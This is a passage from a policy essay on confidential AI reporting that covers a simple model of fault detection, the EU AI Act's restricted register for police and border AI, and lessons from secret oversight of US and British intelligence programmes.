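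In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss add that people often misdiagnose capture. They distinguish strong capture, in which regulation does the public more harm than good, from weak capture, in which it does less good than it could, and they suspect that strong capture is much rarer. If they are right, the risk of capture is a poor reason to give up on confidential reporting, since a weakly captured regulator is still better than none. But outsiders need evidence to tell the two apart, and a regulator that keeps all its files secret gives them very little. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes capture as a natural result of too little public involvement in making policy, which is another reason to let someone outside the regulator see the files.

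### An illustrative model of detection

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much extra readers might help. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer's file contains evidence of a fault, and the regulator has a 0.5 chance of finding it. If the developer publishes the file, 100 outsiders also read it, each with a 0.01 chance of finding the fault, independently of everyone else. The chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so the chance that the regulator misses it too is 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.18. Publication therefore raises the chance of detection from 0.50 to about 0.82, although each outsider is fifty times less likely than the regulator to find the fault.

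Now suppose that publication adds a 0.05 chance that somebody misuses the file. Let M be the loss from misuse, and L the loss that people avoid if someone finds the fault. Publication increases the chance of avoiding L by about 0.317, so it is worthwhile if

0.05 × M < 0.317 × L,

which means that M must be less than about 6.3 times L. A file about biased hiring software would probably meet this test, because criminals could do little with it. A file that explains how to make a model design a pathogen probably would not.

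The regulator could instead show the file to ten vetted experts, each with a 0.1 chance of finding the fault. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35, so the chance of detection is again about 0.83. This is slightly better than publication, and only ten more people see the file. If the developer then published the file, the 100 outsiders would raise the chance of detection from 0.83 to about 0.94. With the same risk of misuse, publication would be worthwhile only if M were less than about 2.2 times L.

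These results depend heavily on readers making independent mistakes. With 1,000 outsiders, the same formula makes detection almost certain, which is hard to believe because people who have similar training and run similar tests tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all faults are easy to find and half are hard. The regulator has a 0.9 chance of finding an easy fault and a 0.1 chance of finding a hard one, which still averages 0.5. Outsiders and experts still average 0.01 and 0.1, but they are also nine times as likely to find an easy fault as a hard one.

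| Who reads the file | Chance of detection, independent mistakes | Chance of detection, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Regulator and 100 outsiders | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Regulator and ten vetted experts | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The extra readers now spend most of their effort finding faults that the regulator would have found anyway, so publication is worthwhile only if M is less than about 2.5 times L, instead of 6.3 times. If outsiders can find only the faults that the regulator never misses, publication does not improve detection. Who reads the file may therefore matter more than how many people read it. Ten experts who used to work for the same two developers might add less than three experts with quite different backgrounds.

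The model also leaves out other benefits of publication, such as letting people contest decisions, and assumes that somebody acts on whatever readers find. A panel of experts that finds a fault but may not make it public depends on the regulator to act. Some proposals for confidential review try to limit this problem. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would have a confidential panel at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, check whether authors' evidence is really too sensitive to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers contracts that would let a developer block publication of an outside review's findings but still require it to publish the review's purpose and dates, so that people would at least know what to ask about.

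### Is secrecy from the public legitimate?

Some people would object to regulator-only disclosure even if the regulator found every fault. They believe that citizens are entitled to know what their government does in their name, and that secrecy wrongs citizens even if it does them no other harm. They therefore reject the first premise of the argument for it, that the only purpose of disclosure is to prevent harm.

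In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that necessity, the usual defence of government secrecy, cannot give a government the authority to keep secrets. If a government may override people's right to know once a threat is serious enough, officials can argue for a lower threshold each time an unforeseen threat appears, until there is no real limit. In Britain, ministers could block the release of documents in "exceptional circumstances" and used this power over Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner warned that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional. Mokrosinska accepts that people may later be glad that officials kept a secret, but she does not think this makes keeping it a legitimate use of authority.

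Her own earlier article, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), contains the best reply. Citizens in a democracy authorise their government to make decisions within certain limits, and those decisions bind them even when they disagree. They need to know the limits, but not the content of every decision. They can therefore authorise a government to keep some decisions secret, as long as someone can hold it to account, for instance a committee of legislators or the public once the secret is no longer sensitive. She restricts this argument to shallow secrets, where people know that the government is withholding something, and excludes deep secrets, where they do not know that a secret exists.

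The two positions are more compatible than they first appear. If a legislature creates a confidential AI registry through a public law that specifies its contents, citizens have authorised the secrecy, and officials do not have to justify it as necessary. Officials who set up the same registry in secret because they think it necessary have no such authorisation, however well it works. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. That might be true in a rare emergency, but it is a dangerous principle for a permanent registry, because no one outside could ever discover that officials were wrong.

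### Is it ever worth publishing dangerous details?

The opposite objection is that publishing dangerous details is never worthwhile, because nobody can undo it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, since anyone can copy its weights, but rates AI companies' political influence as reversible. On this view, a captured regulator is less harmful than a published method for making a weapon, because voters can replace its leaders but cannot take back the method.

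This argument is persuasive about the method itself. If misuse could kill millions of people, M is usually far more than 6.3 times L, and any panel that reads the details should be small. But an undetected fault can be irreversible too. A regulator might let a developer release an AI model because it wrongly believes the safeguards prevent the model from helping with weapons. M and L are then about the same size, and under the mathematical model even publication could be worthwhile, although ten good experts would achieve nearly as much with less risk. Voters can replace a captured regulator only if they find out about the capture, so they still need to know that the file exists, which rules apply to it, and who besides the regulator has read it.

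## The European Union's non-public register of police and border AI

The EU's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk AI systems with a public part and a secret part. A company that sells exam-marking software will have to describe it in the public part, while one that sells face-matching software to the police will have to fill in a shorter form that only certain officials can read. The European Commission has not yet opened the register, so the only evidence about it is the text of the law, and nobody knows how carefully police forces and their suppliers will complete the forms.

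### How registration works

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for categories of AI system that it calls high-risk. Annex III lists many of these categories, in eight areas that include education, employment and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 49*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must register itself and the system before first selling it or putting it into use. A public authority that wants to use the system must then register and link its entry to the provider's. Private users do not have to register, so the register will show which state schools use an exam-marking program but will include private schools only if they volunteer the information.

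A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system falls within one of the eight areas, for example because it only prepares material for a person to assess. The provider must still register the system, so that others can see the decision.

*Article 71* makes the European Commission responsible for running the database, but providers and public authorities enter the information themselves. Anyone will be able to read the public part, which must be machine-readable, so a journalist could download every public entry and count how many cities use AI to assess benefit claims. Only the authorities and the Commission can see entries for real-world trials of high-risk systems, unless the provider agrees to publish them.

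The register does not cover general-purpose models, whose developers report to the Commission under separate rules (see "Confidential reports on frontier AI capabilities").

### Who can read the restricted section

Article 49(4) of the AI Act creates a "secure non-public section" of the EU database for high-risk AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. This section includes biometric systems, which use faces, fingerprints and similar data, when authorities use them in these areas. AI that helps judges research the law is also high-risk, but its entry will be public.

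Only the Commission and certain national authorities may read the restricted section. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* requires each country to choose as its authority either its data-protection authority or another body that meets the same legal conditions, including independence. This is sensible because a police ministry could not simply appoint itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU bodies such as Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. Article 49(4) does not mention the Supervisor, but one of the Act's definitions treats it as the national authority for EU bodies, so it can presumably read their entries.

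Courts, parliaments, researchers and equality bodies (the public organisations that enforce anti-discrimination law) cannot read the register. Equality bodies can ask the supervising authority for documents they need, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the authority to respond without undue delay and to get the documents from the provider or the police if necessary. But equality bodies have to suspect that a system exists before they can ask about it, because they cannot browse the register.

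### One face-matching system, two entries

In a hypothetical case, a company sells two versions of its face-matching software. A city council uses one at its swimming pools to recognise people it has barred. A police force uses the other after a crime to compare security camera images with photographs of people it has arrested. Assuming both uses are lawful, both are high-risk, but only the police entry goes into the restricted section.

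The European Commission's text of *Annex VIII* lists 13 items for the provider to enter and five for the public authority. The table uses invented details for the swimming pools.

| Item | Public entry for the pools | Restricted entry for the police |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | The company | Included |
| Anyone who files on the provider's behalf | A consultant | Included |
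| Provider's authorised representative | None needed | Included |
| Trade name and reference | Product name and version | Included |
| Intended purpose and the functions supported | Recognising barred visitors at the entrance | Included |
| Data used and how the system works, in brief | Compares camera images with photographs of barred visitors and alerts staff to close matches | Left out |
| Status | In service | Included |
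| Certificate details | Number, issuer and expiry date | Left out |
| Scan of the certificate | Attached | Left out |
| EU countries where the system is available | Spain and Portugal | Included |
| Declaration that the system meets EU requirements | Attached | Left out |
| Instructions for use | Warn of more mistakes in poor light and with children | Left out |
| Link to more information (optional) | The company's website | Left out |
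| Authority's name and contact details | The city council | Included |
| Person who files for the authority | The head of leisure services | Included |
| Link to the provider's entry | Added | Included |
| Summary of the fundamental rights assessment | Staff check each alert, because a wrong match could humiliate a child | Left out |
| Summary of the data-protection assessment | The system deletes other visitors' images within seconds | Left out |

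The police entry is hidden, and it also lacks eight of the 18 items, including those most useful for judging whether the system is safe to use. A reader could learn that the police have a face-matching system and who made it, but not that it makes more mistakes in poor light.

Non-public entries contain less information than public ones, even though criminals cannot read them. The omissions may be meant to limit the damage from a leak, because someone who broke into the database could learn about police systems across the EU. That is a good reason to leave out instructions that describe a system's weaknesses, but a poor one to leave out the declaration of conformity, which would be of little use to a criminal.

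The supervising authority can also get much of the missing information in other ways. Article 74 gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. It can see the source code if it needs the code to check that the system complies with the Act and other tests have not been enough. Article 27 requires the police to send it the results of their fundamental rights assessment. Under Article 43, the authority may itself have certified the system, and would then already have the certificate.

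The sparse entries will mainly make it harder for the authority to decide which systems to inspect. Suppose it has 200 police systems on its register and enough staff to inspect ten a year. A short description of how each system works would help it choose the ones that seem most likely to make mistakes. Without those descriptions, it has to request all 200 files or choose largely by each system's purpose.

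The Act's lists of required information, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex II*, include a summary of the plan for a real-world trial. Article 49(4) also exempts police and border systems from providing this summary, although the authority that approves the trial will have seen the plan.

### Systems that the provider says are not high-risk

The Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, changed the entries for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk. The Commission had wanted to end the duty to register these systems. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry mostly welcomed the idea, while civil-society groups and some legislators feared a loophole. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that negotiators had restored the duty.

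The Omnibus shortened the registration form. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for deciding that a system is not high-risk, or list the EU countries where it is available. A public entry must still state which of the Act's legal conditions the provider relies on, but a restricted entry does not have to.

Suppose a company sells police forces a program that sorts camera images before an officer looks at them, and decides that it is not high-risk. Its restricted entry will give the program's name, provider, purpose and status, but no reason for the company's decision. Police forces that use the program don't have to register, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. If the company is based in Sweden, the Portuguese authority may therefore be unable to tell from the register whether any force in Portugal uses the program. The authority can ask for the written assessment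 that the company must have prepared before the first sale, but it first needs a reason to ask. The list of countries would have been easy to keep, and Article 49(4) still refers to it.

### Infrastructure and national security

High-risk systems that help keep power grids, water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure safe will go on national registers and will not appear in either part of the EU register. Article 49 does not say what the national registers must contain or who may read them, so a government could meet the requirement with a spreadsheet that only one ministry sees. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a list of the software that protects each country's water supply would be useful to a saboteur.

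National security systems do not have to go on any register. The AI Act excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act does not apply to an intelligence service's use of a face-matching system, but a police force that also uses the system to solve burglaries has to register.

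The word "exclusively" means a government cannot exempt a police system just because intelligence agencies also use it. But if a government wrongly describes a police system as purely for national security, the register will have no entry for the data-protection authority to question. Other kinds of oversight have to deal with that problem (see "How classified programmes are overseen").

### The duty of confidentiality

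Officials who read the restricted entries must also keep them confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations, and public and national security (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

If the police developed a system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises. The supervising authority can see it immediately on request or take a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. An authority with no cleared staff therefore cannot use its right of access.

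When authorities share confidential information with each other or with the Commission, the recipient must consult the originating authority before disclosing it. The recipient must also consult the police or border force that uses the system if disclosure would endanger public and national security. The police have no formal veto because the Act requires only consultation, but few data-protection officials would want to publish something the police had warned was dangerous.

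Authorities may ask only for information that is strictly necessary to assess a system's risks or exercise their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. This limits what a thief could steal. Deletion could also make an authority harder to hold to account, because the authority may no longer have the evidence when an auditor asks why it cleared a system.

### When the rules start

The duty to register formally began on 2 August 2026, but the database is not open yet. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission would not open it until the second half of 2027. The Commission has a trial version online. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, systems in "certain security-relevant areas will only be visible to specific national authorities".

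The Omnibus postponed most of the rules for Annex III systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 49, which is in a different part of the Act and requires companies to register high-risk systems. The duty to register therefore begins more than a year before the definition of a high-risk system takes effect. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the Act give December 2027 as the start of the obligations for these systems, and few companies are likely to try to register sooner.

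Existing police systems have even longer to comply. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, the rules generally do not apply unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those that hold visa applications and asylum seekers' fingerprints, have until the end of 2030.

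Suppliers have an incentive to sell early. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warning that this incentive is strongest for suppliers of the riskiest systems, because they have the most obligations to avoid. A police force that buys a face-matching system in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before it had to register. The supplier could keep selling the same version to other forces during that time.

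### Is the secrecy justified?

The civil-liberties group Statewatch has criticised the Act's treatment of police and border AI. Statewatch's *Cop out* lists uses that studies for EU institutions have identified, such as looking for "irregular travelling patterns" in plane and other traffic, monitoring how well individual migrants integrate, and assigning asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch considers some of the possible uses "incredibly invasive". As far as it knew, nobody was using AI for these three purposes, and it thought preventing such uses would take political and legal challenges.

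The restricted section makes such a challenge harder. If a government starts using AI to assign people to detention centres, its entry in the register will probably be the first official record of the system, but Statewatch will not be able to read it. The group will have to rely on leaks, public-records requests, or contract notices, which EU law requires for many large government purchases. A contract notice may therefore publish a supplier's name that is secret in the register.

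The Council, which represents the national governments, sought more secrecy than the final Act allows. Its 2022 negotiating position would have exempted police and border systems from registration altogether. It wanted to protect sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as data about police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The Dutch state had made a similar argument about SyRI.

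The security case for secrecy is strong for some details. Knowing which camera angles a face-matching system cannot handle could help someone planning a robbery, and knowing which border posts have no system could help a smuggler. The case is much weaker for a system's existence and general purpose. Most robbers already assume that the police will look at camera footage, and reading that software helps with the search would not tell them how to avoid it.

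Publishing an entry could sometimes do harm. For example, border guards might have a new program that recognises forged passports by a flaw the forgers have not noticed, and forgers who learned of the program might start looking for the flaw. A government could deal with such cases by delaying publication or by describing the purpose in general terms, such as "checking travel documents". Article 49(4) instead hides every entry from the public permanently, whether or not publishing it would do harm.

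### How someone wrongly flagged could find out

Suppose the police system wrongly picks out a bus driver as the best match for a man who robbed a shop. Officers search the driver's flat, question him and let him go the next day. He wants to know why they suspected him.

Users of a high-risk AI system that helps to make decisions about people must normally tell those people about it. For the police, however, the AI Act refers to the EU's data-protection rules for law enforcement, which let countries delay or withhold information that might hamper an investigation. The non-public register will not help a suspect who was matched by such a system and then released without charge. If prosecutors had charged him, his lawyer might have found the match in the case file, but without a charge there may never be a trial.

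If he does suspect that AI was involved, he can ask for an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and the main elements of that decision, if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The police could argue that an officer decided to question him after looking at the photographs himself, and that the software only suggested where to look. National law can also restrict the right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical impact, partly because data-protection law already contains a similar one.

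He can also complain to the supervising authority. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may do so, even if the system has not affected them, so Statewatch could complain too. But he and Statewatch would both need grounds, which are hard to find when the system is secret.

His best chance may be data-protection law. If the police refuse to show him the data they hold on him, he can ask the data-protection authority to check it. In many countries this will be the same authority that reads the restricted register, so its staff could look up the face-matching system, visit the police and find the mistake. But they may be allowed to tell him only that they have carried out the necessary checks. The Act gives him no right to compensation, so he would have to claim it under other laws and show what had gone wrong.

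The EU could help people who are falsely matched without publishing anything about how the system works. It could require the police to tell them about the false match once the investigation is over, much as German law requires notification for many kinds of covert surveillance.

### American and British lists

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. State and local police, who do most American policing, do not have to contribute. The inventories also leave out intelligence agencies, national security systems and the military's individual uses, and agencies can withhold sensitive details about law enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security nevertheless lists face matching at airports and border crossings in its public inventory.

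Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to publish what an algorithmic tool does and how it works. Central government departments and some of their agencies must use it. Local police forces do not have to, although a few have published records. Exemptions cover national security and information that a department could withhold under public-records law.

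Both countries' lists have large gaps on policing, but the American one does show that US border officers use face matching. Travellers will not be able to find out from the EU's register whether European border guards do the same.

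## How classified programmes are overseen

The EU's register and the American inventories leave out the AI that intelligence agencies use. Legislators, inspectors general and judges oversee it in secret. The United States and Britain had such overseers long before they had much AI, and leaks and official inquiries have since shown how well that oversight worked. The overseers caught some serious violations that no outsider could have found. But they also accepted false descriptions of the programmes they oversaw for years, and American judges repeatedly approved a surveillance programme that an ordinary court later found illegal.

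### Notice to Congress

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate inquiry under Frank Church found that American intelligence agencies had plotted to assassinate foreign leaders, opened citizens' letters and spied on civil-rights leaders. In response, the Senate and the House of Representatives each set up a permanent intelligence committee. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the inquiry's archive became eligible for public release only in October 2026.

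By law, the president must ensure that intelligence agencies keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Members meet in secure rooms, employ staff with security clearance, can subpoena officials and help to set the agencies' budget. The budget request for national intelligence for 2027 was $81.9 billion. But the committees do not always know what they are paying for. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported a complaint from the House committee that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding did not appear in the documents meant to justify it. Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, and only one has ever had a clean audit.

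Covert actions, in which the government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role, have stricter rules. The president must approve each one in writing and tell the intelligence committees before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can limit this notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee. This is called Gang of Eight notice. The other committee members get a general description, and after 180 days the president must either give them the details or explain why not.

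A briefing for so few people can leave them unable to judge what they hear. In July 2003 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, Jay Rockefeller, was briefed on a programme that intercepted some Americans' international calls without warrants. He was not allowed to discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and locked a copy of the letter in the committee's safe. The programme continued, and the *New York Times* revealed it more than two years later.

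The Defense Department keeps its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which are open to far fewer people than an ordinary security clearance would allow. Each year it must send the congressional defence committees a short description of each programme, including its costs and main milestones. It cannot start a new programme until 30 days after notifying them. The defence secretary can waive the full report for an exceptionally sensitive programme, and then must inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee.

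The defence and intelligence committees therefore see different classified information. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programmes impeded its oversight, and asked for a yearly space briefing free of those restrictions. The same separation could easily impede oversight of an AI system that picks out missile launchers in satellite images for both a spy agency and the air force.

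### Inspectors general

Inspectors general come closest of all the overseers of classified programmes to carrying out an inspection. They work inside the agency, can open its files and question its staff, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. Members of Congress mostly see what the agency chooses to bring to a briefing.

Inspectors general have limited independence. The defence secretary can stop the department's inspector general from doing an audit if national security requires it, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

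A separate inspector general covers the intelligence agencies as a group. The House committee's bill would give this office the law-enforcement powers that inspectors general of cabinet departments already have. Federal News Network reported that Christopher Fox, who holds the post, told legislators that such powers could have exposed past abuses sooner and preserved the evidence. His point about evidence is a good one, though he has an obvious interest in a stronger office. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes, some of which showed its officers interrogating prisoners.

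### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 members from ordinary federal judges, and they serve for up to seven years. Government lawyers submit an application, and a judge decides without hearing from the target, because a target who knew about the surveillance would avoid it.

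From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved more than 33,900 applications and rejected 11. Critics called it a rubber stamp. The judges replied that they often sent applications back before making a formal decision, and they counted substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters they handled during three months of 2013. This is reasonable evidence that the judges read the applications, but they could question only the information the applications contained.

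Since 2015 the court has had to keep a list of at least five outside advisers with security clearance. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. An adviser can argue that the government has misread the law, a role nobody in the courtroom had before.

Advisers are less useful when the government has its facts wrong. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. For example, the FBI did not mention that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, which might have explained some of his meetings with Russians. The court had no outside adviser in the case, but an adviser who read the same applications would probably not have known about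 this omission, which the inspector general found by reading the FBI's files.

### Britain's committee and tribunal

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them, ministers can withhold information from the committee, and it must send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them. In 2018 it abandoned an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers involved. It sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020.

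The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance. Anyone who thinks an intelligence agency may have spied on them can complain without proving it, and the tribunal can examine the agency's secret records. This solves the problem of the bus driver in the European example, who could not complain without evidence that only the police held. But if the tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it tells the person only that it has made no determination in their favour, so they cannot tell whether the agency spied on them legally or did not spy on them.

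### Bulk telephone records

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order people or companies to hand over "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court began ordering telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of their customers' calls. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Most of the customers had no connection with terrorism.

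To protect privacy, the court allowed NSA analysts to search for a phone number only if they had a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that it was connected with certain terrorist groups. The NSA's computers also compared each day's new records with an alert list of numbers. The agency told the court that every number on the list had met the reasonable-suspicion standard.

The court had been told that every identifier on the NSA's list met the required standard. In January 2009, after an NSA briefing, Justice Department lawyers realised that this was untrue and told the court. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers, about 11 percent, had met the standard. The NSA said it had thought the standard applied only to searches of its stored archive, which Judge Reggie Walton found very hard to believe. The NSA also admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

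Walton wrote that violations had been so frequent that a critical part of the court's safeguards had "never functioned effectively". From March the NSA needed the court's permission for each search, except in life-threatening emergencies. The court lifted this restriction in September, after the NSA reviewed the whole system.

Secret oversight worked here, but slowly. No journalist or campaigner could have found the violation, because none of them knew the programme existed. Once the judge had the facts, he used his power to act on them. But nobody told him for more than two and a half years, and until then he and his colleagues had relied on descriptions from an agency that did not understand its own system. The court had no engineers of its own to examine the software.

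The court did much worse at judging whether the programme was legal. Section 215 allowed the government to collect records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because they included a terrorist's calls, which analysts could find only by having the rest. At least 14 judges accepted this argument, but none wrote an opinion explaining why it fitted the law until August 2013, after the leaker Edward Snowden had revealed the programme.

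Voters could read Section 215 of the Patriot Act, but the government's interpretation of it was classified. Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned of that interpretation, but he could not explain why without disclosing classified information. Congress renewed the law that year. The government had prepared a classified paper about the programme for all members of Congress, but the House intelligence committee did not share it with the rest of the House.

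The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read classified files, examined the programme after the leak. In January 2014 it concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board reasoned that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the law provided for records to go to the FBI, whereas the NSA was receiving them. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also found no evidence that officials had acted in bad faith.

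A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that the programme was illegal. The government argued that Congress had approved the secret interpretation by renewing the law, but the judges replied that Congress could hardly have approved something many of its members did not know about. Congress ended the bulk collection the next month.

The appeals court could hear the case only because of the leak. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Four months later the *Guardian* published a secret order to a Verizon subsidiary, so the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that the NSA had its records.

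The surveillance court found that its rules had been broken but missed the more basic legal problem, which ordinary judges found once someone could argue the other side. An outside adviser might have raised that problem in 2006. Another check, the privacy board, has been weaker since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

### The CIA's detention programme

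The CIA secretly held suspected terrorists from 2002 and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, on some of them. It first told the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee about the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The full committee learned of them on 6 September 2006, a few hours before President George W. Bush announced the programme on television.

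The committee began a full investigation in 2009, after learning about the destroyed videotapes. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of over 6,700 pages. The committee published a summary in December 2014. The CIA had held at least 119 people and used the techniques on at least 39 of them, though it had told the committee it had held fewer than 100. By the committee's count, at least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention.

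The most serious finding was that the CIA had repeatedly given false information to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The committee examined the 20 examples of success that the CIA had cited most often and concluded that all were wrong in fundamental respects. For instance, the CIA said the techniques had produced the information that exposed José Padilla, an American who wanted to build a radioactive bomb. But a prisoner had given the FBI that information in April 2002, about four months before the CIA started using the techniques on him.

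In its reply, the CIA admitted that it had been unprepared to run prisons and had made serious mistakes and some inaccurate statements. It denied that it had systematically and intentionally misled anyone. It maintained that prisoners who underwent the techniques had provided intelligence that helped to stop attacks, although nobody could know whether other methods would have produced the same intelligence. Six Republican members of the committee dissented. They complained that the investigators had not interviewed any of the CIA officers involved, which the committee's majority attributed to a criminal investigation under way at the time.

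Whether CIA officers lied or believed their own success stories is disputed, but either way the committee received false information and could not check it from a briefing. It found the errors only after its staff could read the original cables. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to computer files that the Senate staff were using.

The inspector general was the most effective overseer while the programme was running, able to find the facts and embarrass the CIA but not to stop the programme. A secret review in May 2004 found that interrogators had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, and had waterboarded another man 183 times. The CIA's director suspended the techniques within weeks, but the CIA resumed them that summer after new legal assurances. In 2007 a later director ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's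 office.

### Intelligence sharing in Britain

Snowden's documents also showed that the NSA collected emails and other messages from American internet companies. The British campaign group Liberty and several other organisations suspected that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could get their communications from the NSA without following British rules. They complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

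The Intelligence and Security Committee had already examined cases in which GCHQ had received such intelligence, and in July 2013 it reported that GCHQ had not broken or evaded British law. Its members could see secret files that Liberty could not. But they had mainly checked whether GCHQ followed the rules, and the campaigners also complained that nobody outside government knew what the rules were.

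Under the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must have a legal basis that people can know about. They should be able to tell roughly when an agency might watch them, though they need not learn whether it is doing so. During the case, the government agreed to publish a short description of its internal safeguards. Under these safeguards, officials could normally ask the Americans for raw intercepted messages only if they already had a British warrant that covered the target, and they had to handle the messages much as if GCHQ had intercepted them.

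In December 2014 the tribunal ruled that the arrangements were now lawful. In February 2015 it ruled that they had been unlawful until the government published the safeguards. This was its first ruling against an intelligence agency in its 15 years. Publishing a page or two of text had made the arrangements lawful, without any change in how GCHQ handled messages.

Campaigners were disappointed by how little the government had to disclose, but the ruling is useful to anyone designing a secret register. The government kept the safeguards secret for years and then published them without any apparent harm to its operations, so it could have published them at the start.

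The tribunal also found two violations that only a body with access to GCHQ's files could have detected. In June 2015 it ruled that GCHQ had kept one human-rights group's emails for longer than its internal rules allowed, and had not followed its own procedure in selecting another group's messages for examination. The tribunal named the first group as an Egyptian organisation. Nine days later it wrote to correct this, saying the emails belonged to Amnesty International. An ordinary court could have made the same mistake, but there the two organisations would have seen the evidence and might have noticed it.

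### The 2024 inventories of national-security AI

President Biden's memorandum NSM-25 (White House, 2024) was the first attempt to make American agencies list their classified uses of AI. It applied to intelligence agencies and any other agency that used AI in a national security system. Each had to keep a yearly inventory of its "high-impact" uses and send updates to its head and the president's national security adviser.

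The White House's public *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) defined a use as high-impact if officials relied mainly on the AI's output for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, privacy or civil rights, among other things. Examples included tracking people in real time by their faces and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. For each use, the inventory had to describe the purpose, the expected benefits, the risks and how the agency was managing those risks.

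Some uses were banned, such as an agency letting AI make the final decision on a person's asylum claim or using it to target people only because they had exercised their right to free speech. Departments could add to the lists of banned and high-impact uses, but had to publish any unclassified additions.

Agencies had to test each high-impact system under realistic conditions and assess its risks before using it. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers each year. Outsiders could not learn what any waiver was for, but a journalist or senator could notice a sharp rise in the number and ask about it.

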